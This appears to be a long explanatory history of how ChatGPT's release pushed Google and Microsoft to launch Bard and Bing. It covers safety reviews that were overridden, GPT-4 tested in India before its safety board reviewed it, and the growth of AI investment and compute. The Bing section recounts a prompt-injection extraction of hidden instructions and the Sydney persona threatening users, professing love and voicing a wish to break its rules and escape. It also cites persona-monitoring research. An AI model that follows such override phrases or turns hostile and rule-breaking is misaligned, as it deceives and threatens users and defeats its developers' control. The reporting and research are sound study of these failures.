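Google's ordinary reviews applied its AI Principles, a 2018 charter whose commitments include avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. A central team called Responsible Innovation, directed by Jen Gennai, was responsible for upholding them. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process* describes how a review worked. Any team could request one. The reviewers identified the relevant principles, weighed the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and compared the case with earlier ones. They consulted experts on privacy, security and fairness where necessary, then decided whether Google should pursue the application.

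The 2022 progress update describes a weaker role for the reviewers. They provided "launch guidance", which could mean approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough rework. They measured risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and also considered the harm of not launching. These reviews did sometimes hold up a product. Google did not release its image generator Imagen in 2022, partly because it found in its assessments that the model reproduced social stereotypes.

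However, two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for research papers, Google Cloud's products and deals, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Bloomberg's investigation, reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

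After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai summarised Walker's message for her staff: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards, according to the newspaper's investigation, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

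Gennai told her team in December that it might have to make compromises too. Google scored its products on how ready they were for release, and in some categories, such as child safety, they still had to reach 100%. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so they can't be converted into a share of biased answers. Employees also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

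### What the reviewers and testers found

Staff objected to Bard before it launched. In February, an employee wrote to an internal group that "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. Shortly before the March launch, Google asked employees to test the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. A third said its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death".

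Two reviewers on Gennai's team then submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release because Bard was not ready. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed this recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg also reported that she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the New York Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

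The two accounts are partly compatible, since Gennai may have added risks to the list while making some of them sound less serious. Her reply about the recommendation reads more like a defence of removing it than a denial that she did. Her reply is also hard to reconcile with Google's outline of the process, in which reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, though it fits the "launch guidance" in the 2022 update better. By her account, calling Bard an experiment took away the reviewers' say on the most important question. The leaders could reasonably have overruled the two reviewers, but they should have known what the reviewers had recommended.

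Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates. Some employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Gaurav Nemade, who had worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, saw "some positive changes" from the code red. Another former employee said that before the code red, engineers could have trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models.

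The test results alone do not prove that Google was reckless, since a company tests a product to find dangerous answers before its customers do. It matters more what Google fixed afterwards. Gennai said that the continued training and safeguards had made Bard safer, but neither investigation established whether it still gave the same advice about planes and diving after the launch. The treatment of the staff who raised such problems is more worrying. Workers told Bloomberg that Google had instructed those responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of its generative AI tools. (The company was not alone in weakening such teams.)

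### Documented harm and feared harm

Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March 2023. Prakash (2023) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that Pichai warned "things will go wrong", and that Bard was soon calling Google a monopoly and asking the government to break it up. Users mostly preferred OpenAI's products. According to The Decoder, Pichai compared Bard's small model to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars.

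The documented damage was mainly false statements and embarrassment. Alphabet's shares, which had fallen as low as $88 after ChatGPT's release, recovered to above $122 by May. In June, Google reminded its employees to review code from Bard and other chatbots carefully before relying on it.

The worst outcomes Gennai's team had warned about were that chatbots could hurt users who became emotionally attached to them and could help people carry out mass harassment. The advice about planes and diving came from employees' tests, and neither Bloomberg nor the New York Times reported that anyone had been harmed by following Bard's advice. But both investigations appeared within about a month of Bard's public opening, so they were unlikely to pick up slower or rarer harms. Bard also had a fairly small audience at first. Its website had about 50 million visits in April and 142.6 million in June, when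 ChatGPT's had 1.8 billion.

ChatGPT also did not quickly hurt Google's search business, whose market share had risen slightly, to 93.1%, by July. Google still had reason for alarm, since people could change their habits gradually, and in a May survey 60% of Americans aged 16 to 34 said they preferred asking ChatGPT to searching with Google. But the market share suggests that Google had time for a few more months of testing.

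Google continued its reviews after launching Bard. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company carried out more than 500 that year, more than twice as many as in 2022, and that they covered all its generative AI projects. Google also tested for situations in which people might mistake Bard for a human and limited how the chatbot could refer to itself as one, which partly addressed the team's worry about emotional attachment. If the figures are right, coverage was better than under the largely voluntary system that employees had described in April. But the number of reviews does not show how thorough they were, or whether reviewers could now stop a launch.

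### Research secrecy and the merged laboratory

ChatGPT also changed how Google did research. In February 2023, Dean told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Google would now publish papers only after it had turned the research into products. Dean had run his department much like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

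Google had suppressed papers before, as Gebru and Mitchell had experienced, but mainly when they were critical of its technology. The new rule also covered useful discoveries. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google laid off in January, explained the reasoning in a blog post quoted in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He wrote that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that a company in "wartime mode" also has to care how fast its competitors' share is growing.

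OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a transformer, a design Google had published, so keeping discoveries private made commercial sense for Google. The effect on safety is harder to judge. Secrecy may slow competitors and so reduce the risk from accelerating AI development, but it also means that outside researchers and governments learn about new methods later, often when the methods are already in a product, and have less time to adjust.

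In April 2023, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote that the new unit would help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, took charge of it. He had recently urged AI developers to be more cautious, and now had to produce Gemini, the family of models Google meant to use to catch up with OpenAI.

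Google eventually caught up. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, telling staff that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2025). But new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon put Google behind again, and by August 2026 it had delayed its next flagship model by two months because tests showed it trailing in areas such as coding.

That month, Hassabis handed control of the laboratory to a deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became its chair, while Dean left the company. Cai (2026), in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reported that Google was also moving several nontechnical teams from DeepMind into its own corporate structure. Some staff feared that the laboratory would lose more of its protection from commercial interests. Google had been reducing DeepMind's independence since buying it in 2014,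 and ChatGPT gave the company a much stronger reason to continue.

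## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and its Sydney persona

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. Within ten days, the chatbot had scolded one user who corrected it about the year, called another a threat and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. Microsoft then limited conversations to five exchanges. Users and journalists called the erratic persona Sydney, after the chatbot's internal code name.

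Microsoft began work on Bing's chatbot before ChatGPT's release. Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* dates the idea to the summer of 2022, when OpenAI shared its next GPT model with the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tested the model by asking it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and then write the result in English characters. He decided that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in Communications Today.

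ChatGPT therefore did not start Microsoft's project, but it may have affected how carefully Microsoft finished it. The newspaper found that ChatGPT's success had made both Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks.

### Search results and hidden instructions

Microsoft told early users in its *Experience Guide* (2023) that the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT", but did not name the model. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, announced in *Confirmed* that Bing was running on GPT-4, customised for search. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing's users had been talking to an early version for five weeks. Microsoft had made the model available to the public while OpenAI was still holding GPT-4 back for safety work.

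When a user asked something, Bing could search the web and add extracts from the results to the text that the model received. Microsoft calls these extracts grounding data because they are meant to tie the answer to real pages. The text also contained the conversation so far and, at the top, instructions from Microsoft that users could not see. The model had no other memory of the chat. It produced each reply by continuing this text, so the instructions, a web page and a user's earlier insult could all influence it.

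The hidden instructions gave the chatbot the code name Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, extracted the instructions within about a day of the launch. He told the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document. This trick is known as prompt injection.

The chatbot revealed the name to the Associated Press without being tricked. In a conversation described in Fortune (2023), it brought up Sydney unprompted, denied it when questioned and finally replied that "Sydney does not reveal the name 'Sydney' to the user". That reply repeated one of Microsoft's instructions and violated it. Microsoft's written instructions could influence the model but not reliably control it.

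### Warnings from Microsoft's staff and from OpenAI

About ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft raised similar concerns about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They wrote in several documents that it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society. Some staff thought a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers.

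Three people involved told the New York Times that Microsoft's ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its guidelines on responsible AI. Natasha Crampton, who ran the office that wrote the guidelines, replied that experts across the company had worked on Bing and that "key people" had access to the training data. She added that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. Both accounts of access to the data may be true, since the "key people" may not have included the ethics experts.

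Microsoft was also breaking up Ethics and Society, one of its largest ethics teams. In October 2022, it moved most of the members to other groups. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team, and an executive assured them in December that their work was still vital. After the launch, they recorded further worries that users could come to depend on the chatbot, believe its false answers or mistake it for a human because it wrote "I" and used emojis. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March. Crampton said that hundreds of employees were still working on ethics.

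That same month, Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to "worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes by a lead of only weeks. Microsoft had by then already had to fix problems with Bing after releasing it. Because the email came after Bing's launch, it is not evidence of why Microsoft launched when it did.

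OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of releasing a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune. It reportedly said that reducing the inaccurate and strange replies might take time. This would have been the most relevant of the warnings, because it described the fault that users soon ran into, while the ethicists had mainly predicted harm to society. OpenAI did not publicly oppose the launch, and Altman appeared at Microsoft's event.

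If the report is right, OpenAI asked Microsoft for more patience than it had shown when it launched ChatGPT. It had some reason to treat the two products differently, since Bing's underlying model was new and ChatGPT's was not. Competition between the partners was also a factor. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", while others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT.

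### The test in India

A user in India gave the most specific warning on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, by complaining on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot that had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the exchange, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. In response to the complaint, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* questioned the ethics of releasing the chatbot so early.

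In a February 2023 statement reported by Semafor, Microsoft said it had been testing the Sydney feature on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the tests or their findings at the outset, although transparency is one of the company's principles for responsible AI.

At least one of the models later turned out not to be so early. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulator required them. They agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. The review includes finding out what the model can do.

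Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in June 2024 that the company's board rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he gave the example of a version of Bing that Microsoft had quietly tested in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. Microsoft denied the account. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated the allegation as rather thin because it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times report.

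Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first said that the Indian tests did not use GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the board had evaluated it.

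Microsoft's confirmation and Campbell's testimony make it fairly certain that people in India used GPT-4 before the board reviewed it. Madhyamam also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, but this is less certain. It is also unclear whether the complaint of 23 November concerned GPT-4. The timing fits, but Microsoft may have been running more than one version.

Campbell thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", though she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. Letting a partner skip a safety review sets a poor precedent. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the Indian deployment was also one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

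If the test was already under way in November, the companies bypassed their review before ChatGPT came out, so the race that followed cannot have caused the lapse. The prospect of taking some of Google's search business gave Microsoft enough reason to hurry.

### "Show that they can dance"

Microsoft presented the new Bing at its headquarters the day after Google announced Bard, and opened it to a limited number of people on a waiting list. Nadella told The Verge he hoped Microsoft's moves would make Google "come out and show that they can dance" (also reported in Fortune, 2023), and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance".

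Nadella's remark was unusually candid. He presented a competitor's hurried response as an achievement, whereas OpenAI had at least described a race as a danger it wanted to avoid. The remark made commercial sense for Microsoft because Bing had a small share of the search market and, unlike Google, little to lose from upsetting it. The boast was partly salesmanship, since Google had already begun its response in December.

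Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes. Willison noted that the chatbot had made up financial figures when asked to compare companies, which he considered close to a worst case for a search engine. He wondered whether anyone had checked the examples. Bard's error about the telescope drew far more attention, but Microsoft's errors were arguably worse, since people might rely on a company's accounts when deciding where to invest.

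Three days after the launch, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay, the Twitter bot the company had withdrawn in 2016. He said the lesson had been to "get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", rather than never to try again. Tay had copied abuse from its users, but the new Bing soon produced hostile messages for people who had not been abusive.

### Three conversations

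One of the first widely shared examples came from a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver, whose screenshots Willison collected. In a fairly short chat, the user asked where to see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out in December 2022. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet and insisted that the year was still 2022. When the user politely and accurately corrected it, the chatbot called them rude, demanded an apology and wrote "I have been a good Bing".

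Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had posted Sydney's hidden instructions on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it knew and thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts and described him as a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The search results, rather than anything von Hagen said in the conversation, prompted this description.

In the best-known conversation, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. The chatbot was mostly cooperative until Roose brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a personality that people hide. It then wrote about wanting to break its rules and escape the confines of a search engine, gave its name as Sydney and declared its love for Roose, who it claimed was "not happily married". Roose tried to change the subject, but it kept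 coming back to love. Mollman (2023) reported that the conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened".

Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. A language model trained on a great deal of fiction has learned from many stories about machines that want to be free, and a question about its secret desires can prompt it to write another. This makes the first part of the conversation less surprising, but does less to explain why the chatbot kept declaring its love after Roose changed the subject to things such as buying a rake.

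### Why the chatbot turned hostile

Before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week, that the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company believed that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering. It also thought the model sometimes reflected the tone of the messages it received. Microsoft called this a "non-trivial scenario" that most people would not run into.

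Both ideas fit the way the system worked. As a conversation grows, the chatbot's own replies make up more of the text that the model continues, and Microsoft's instructions make up less. One hostile reply makes another more likely, because a character who was angry a moment ago is usually still angry. Microsoft's account comes from people who could inspect the system, but the company wrote "we believe" and published no experiment. The account also covers only some of the cases, since von Hagen's chat was short and Curious_Evolver had not set a hostile tone for the model to reflect.

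On 17 February, the writer Gwern proposed a different cause in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI. He guessed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft and OpenAI had hurriedly trained to imitate sample dialogues, without the RLHF used for ChatGPT. Microsoft confirmed a month later that the model was GPT-4, but Gwern's guess about RLHF remains unconfirmed.

The guess is plausible because a model trained to imitate good conversations learns what a helpful reply looks like, but may see few examples of what to do after a conversation has gone wrong. With RLHF, developers can also mark down sulking or threats in the model's own replies. ChatGPT's users had long conversations too, and it did not become notorious for declaring its love to them. That comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT was using a different model in February. But from March it also offered GPT-4,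 after further safety work by OpenAI, and still nothing like Sydney appeared on the same scale. The difference therefore probably lay in how the companies had trained and instructed the model, though this does not show that RLHF made the difference.

Gwern and others also suspected the search results. Once journalists had written about Sydney, the chatbot could retrieve articles describing it as unstable and then behave as they described. Microsoft confirmed that it fed search data to the model, and von Hagen's conversation is good evidence that such material could change the chatbot's tone. But if the complaint from India is genuine, retrieval cannot have been the original cause, because the chatbot was already insulting people in November 2022, when there was no news about Sydney to find.

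These explanations are compatible. Incomplete training may have left the model prone to breaking character, which a long conversation, a correction or an unflattering web page could each then trigger. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could have tested this properly, for example by running the same conversations with and without each factor, and neither has published such a test.

### Limits on the length of conversations

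Microsoft based its main fix on its explanation of the problem. On 17 February, the day after the New York Times published Roose's transcript, it limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. Starting a new conversation after the fifth turn cleared the accumulated text and left the model with only its instructions, so a quarrel had little time to develop.

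Microsoft relaxed the limit within days, raising it to six turns per conversation on 21 February and to ten by March, as *Bing AI Chat Comes to Edge Browser, Lets You Share to Facebook* reported. It added a counter showing how many turns remained and let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers. It also planned to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions that needed exact facts, such as figures from financial reports, which would address the kind of mistake in its demonstration.

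The limit on conversation length made the chatbot less useful for research that builds on earlier answers, and it did not prevent failures in the first few turns. Roach reported in June that Microsoft had slowly lifted the limit as it refined the model.

Microsoft continued the expansion in the meantime. On 22 February, it was bringing the chatbot to phones, according to the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

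### Whether the launch was worth it

Mehdi defended public testing in an interview with Axios that February. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," he said, as quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The center argued that developers should keep new products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe. Scott agreed with Mehdi, telling Roose that he was glad the conversation had happened in the open and that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab.

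Scott's claim is hard to accept for this fault. Microsoft could have found it by asking a few employees to talk to the chatbot for two hours about something other than search. It did not expect users to do this, and wrote after the first week that it had not fully envisioned chat as "social entertainment". But by then two months of public use of ChatGPT had shown how people use a chatbot, which was one of the things some of Microsoft's own staff had hoped to learn from it.

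Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab. It is unclear whether anyone on the Bing team read the complaint from India, so the company may not have known exactly what would go wrong. But it knew the system produced false answers, and OpenAI had reportedly warned it about strange ones. A public test is useful only if the developer looks at the results before starting a larger one. Microsoft could have introduced the five-turn limit on the first day, since it needed only ten days after launch to add it.

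Still, the failure did little harm. Microsoft had restricted the preview to a limited number of people, 71% of their ratings of its AI answers were positive, and the press coverage described users who were upset or amused rather than injured. The chatbot could search and write, but it could not send an email or spend anyone's money, so nothing came of its threats. A similar failure in a system with those abilities could have been much more serious.

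The better defence of the launch is that outsiders learned from it. Microsoft would have learned from an internal test that its chatbot could turn hostile, but it might have fixed the problem without telling anyone, much as it had kept quiet about India. Because the failure was public, researchers could compare transcripts and argue about the causes, and people who saw a newspaper's front page learned that a large company could lose control of its chatbot's behaviour. Microsoft could have provided much of this by publishing its private test results, but companies rarely volunteer such embarrassing material, and few people would have read it.

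### Later traces and research

Similar behaviour reappeared a year later, in February 2024. A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked the chatbot, which Microsoft had renamed Copilot, not to use emojis because they would cause "extreme pain". According to Fortune (2024), which likened the behaviour to Sydney's, Copilot used one, apologised, did the same three more times and wrote "I don't care if you live or die".

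The exchange can be explained without Sydney having survived inside the newer system. A model that has just ignored a plea may continue as a character who ignores it on purpose, because that makes the text more consistent. The model could also have learned the role from the many Sydney transcripts on the web by then. Either way, the limits on conversation length had not solved the underlying problem, since the tone changed within a few lines.

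Researchers have since found ways to study such changes inside a model. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. The researchers found each pattern by comparing a model's activity under instructions to display a trait with its activity under instructions to avoid it. Developers can monitor these patterns during a conversation to notice a shift in character. Anthropic used Sydney as an example of the problem when it introduced the work.

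*The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, examined drift more directly by measuring how far a model's internal activity moved from its usual state as a helpful assistant over simulated conversations. Models stayed close to that state when the subject was programming, but drifted away when users talked as if to a therapist or pressed the model about its own nature, as Roose had done. Keeping the activity within its normal range made harmful replies less common without noticeably reducing the models' abilities.

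These experiments used other models, so they cannot establish what went wrong with Bing in 2023. They make Microsoft's explanation more credible, but also suggest that a conversation's subject matters as well as its length. A limit on turns applies regardless of subject, restricting a long session about spreadsheets as much as a discussion of the chatbot's secret desires.

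## Investment, computing power and new competitors

Google and Microsoft could release competitors to ChatGPT within months because they already had models to build on. Training stronger models required money, chips and data centres, and ChatGPT's success made investors much more willing to fund this. Its effect on the pace of AI development is less clear, because purchases of AI chips jumped in 2023 but the largest training runs kept growing at about the same rate as before.

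### From users to training runs

A popular chatbot can help fund a stronger model. OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version of ChatGPT in February 2023, and the income and the number of users helped persuade investors that AI would be profitable. Developers spent much of the investors' money renting AI chips from cloud companies, which built data centres to hold more of them. The developers used some of the chips to answer customers' questions and others to train their next models. A model trained with more computation is usually more capable, so it can attract more customers and more money.

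ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put annualised revenue in early 2026 at $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Stanford HAI drew these estimates from company statements and press reports, and treated them as a rough guide.

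Turning investment into computing power, and then into new models, took time. In May 2023, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, forecast revenue of $11 billion for the following quarter, about 50% more than analysts had expected. The chips arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. Elon Musk's company xAI built a data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, which opened in late summer 2024 with the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI released Grok 3, a model trained there, in February 2025.

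The money that ChatGPT attracted therefore probably did little to speed up the development of the most advanced models before 2024. It cannot have sped up the training of GPT-4, which finished in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out.

The record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Stanford HAI put the total power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at its peak.

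### The money year by year

The table compares private investment in AI companies, capital spending by four large technology companies, and sales of Nvidia's AI chips. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and computers. The chip column counts computing power in H100 equivalents, so a chip with a third of an H100's power counts as a third of a unit.

| Year | Private AI investment | Capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Nvidia AI chips sold, in H100 equivalents |
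|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $74bn | about $93bn | – |
| 2021 | $145bn | about $125bn | – |
| 2022 | $113bn | about $150bn | 270,000 |
| 2023 | $104bn | about $140bn | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $151bn | about $217bn | more than 2.8 million |
| 2025 | $345bn | about $360bn | – |

The investment figures come from Stanford HAI, and the chip figures are sums of quarterly estimates by Epoch AI. The capex figures are sums of purchases of property and equipment in the four companies' accounts, with Microsoft's fiscal year ending in June. Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capex at more than $150 billion, which looks too high, since Alphabet's accounts show about $91 billion.

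There are no full-year totals for 2026 yet. In February, the four companies planned to spend about $650 billion in total that year. By June, the combined capital spending of those four and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash their operations generated in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Private investment fell by 8% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. It had already fallen by 22% in 2022 from its peak in 2021, when interest rates were very low. Capital spending also fell slightly in 2023, mainly because Amazon was cutting back after greatly expanding its warehouses during the pandemic. At the end of 2023, these totals alone would not have shown a boom.

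Investment also shifted towards generative AI, which the totals don't show. The 2024 edition of Stanford's index reported that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, while investment in other kinds of AI fell. ChatGPT probably redirected money within the field at first, and the large increase in the total came later. In 2025, generative AI companies received $170.9 billion, nearly half of all private AI investment.

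A few companies received much of this money. Stanford HAI counted 28 deals of more than $1 billion in 2025, up from 15 the year before, including one in which OpenAI raised $40 billion. Companies in the United States attracted $285.9 billion, 23 times as much as those in China. That comparison understates Chinese investment because it leaves out state investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

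### More chips and better chips

The clearest change after ChatGPT's release was in chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2022, 74,000 in the third and 77,000 in the fourth. Its estimate for the fourth quarter of 2023 is about 450,000, nearly six times as many as a year earlier.

Part of that rise came from better chips. Nvidia's H100, announced in March 2022, has about three times the computing power of the chip it replaced. The number of AI chips Nvidia sold in the fourth quarter rose from about 174,000 in 2022 to 466,000 in 2023, or 2.7-fold, and the average chip became about 2.2 times as powerful. Multiplied together, these increases account for the nearly sixfold rise.

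Nvidia had designed the H100 before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the improvement in the chips. It could have caused much of the increase in the number sold, although some customers may have put off orders in 2022 to wait for the new chip, which would make the increase look larger than it was. Customers bought more chips even though the H100 cost about twice as much as its predecessor, which suggests a large increase in demand.

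Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and linked that growth to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the H100. In October 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that growth had slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth shows some signs of having slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

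A lower growth rate can still mean many more new chips. In January 2026, the world's AI chips together had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is more than ten times what Nvidia sold in 2023.

These years are harder to compare with the period before ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, and that of chips from all major designers 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The gap suggests that growth sped up, but the estimates cover different companies, and the Nvidia estimate includes the years after ChatGPT's release.

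### Training compute before and after ChatGPT

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a better indicator of acceleration than total chip sales, because companies also buy chips to run existing products. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the training compute of the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. This average covers fifteen years, so it could hide a change in late 2022.

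Three well-known models offer a rough check. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which it introduced in May 2020, and about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in July 2025. If training compute grows from *C*₁ to *C*₂ in *t* years, it multiplies each year by

(*C*₂ / *C*₁)^(1/*t*).

Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. On these figures, growth did not speed up after ChatGPT and may have slowed a little. Outsiders had to estimate the compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4, and choosing different models would change the rates somewhat, but a doubling of the growth rate would probably still be visible.

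The computing power used in the largest training runs was already growing before ChatGPT, but without ChatGPT's success that growth might have slowed for lack of money. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the cost of the largest run will roughly double or triple each year, even as chips improve, and pass $1 billion within about three years. OpenAI would have found it hard to raise such sums for a research project with few customers.

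Google and Microsoft could have paid for runs of that size out of their profits. It is less clear whether they would have done so without ChatGPT, since Google had been reluctant to release a chatbot and Microsoft was looking for something that could take business from Google. I expect they would have continued, perhaps more slowly.

### Why more money may not mean faster progress

Developers spend part of their money on running models to answer customers' questions, which does not improve the next model. Competitors also repeat one another's work. If five companies each train a model about as good as GPT-4, together they spend five times as much as one company would, and none of them gets beyond GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that the top AI developers do not use much of the world's AI computing power, which also goes to things such as recommending videos and products.

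Returns to scale also diminish. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces a language model's errors in predicting text by a roughly constant percentage, so each further improvement costs far more than the one before.

But progress can also speed up without larger training runs. Money pays for researchers, experiments, and running many copies of a model at once as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring higher than the earlier trend predicted. Steady growth in training compute therefore does not rule out faster progress. But the record came almost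 four years after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to say how much the release contributed to it.

### What event studies measured

Economists have used ChatGPT's release as a natural experiment, because few people outside OpenAI expected it. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang rated how well generative AI could do the tasks in each occupation, then combined the ratings with data on the staff of American listed companies to estimate how exposed each company was. In the two weeks after the release, shares in the most exposed companies returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a valuation premium for exposed companies.

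The difference of about 4% over ten trading days is large, but exposed companies employ many programmers and office workers, and their shares may respond differently to other news, such as changes in expected interest rates. The study also measured how investors expected AI to affect companies that might use it, not whether ChatGPT's release made later AI systems arrive sooner.
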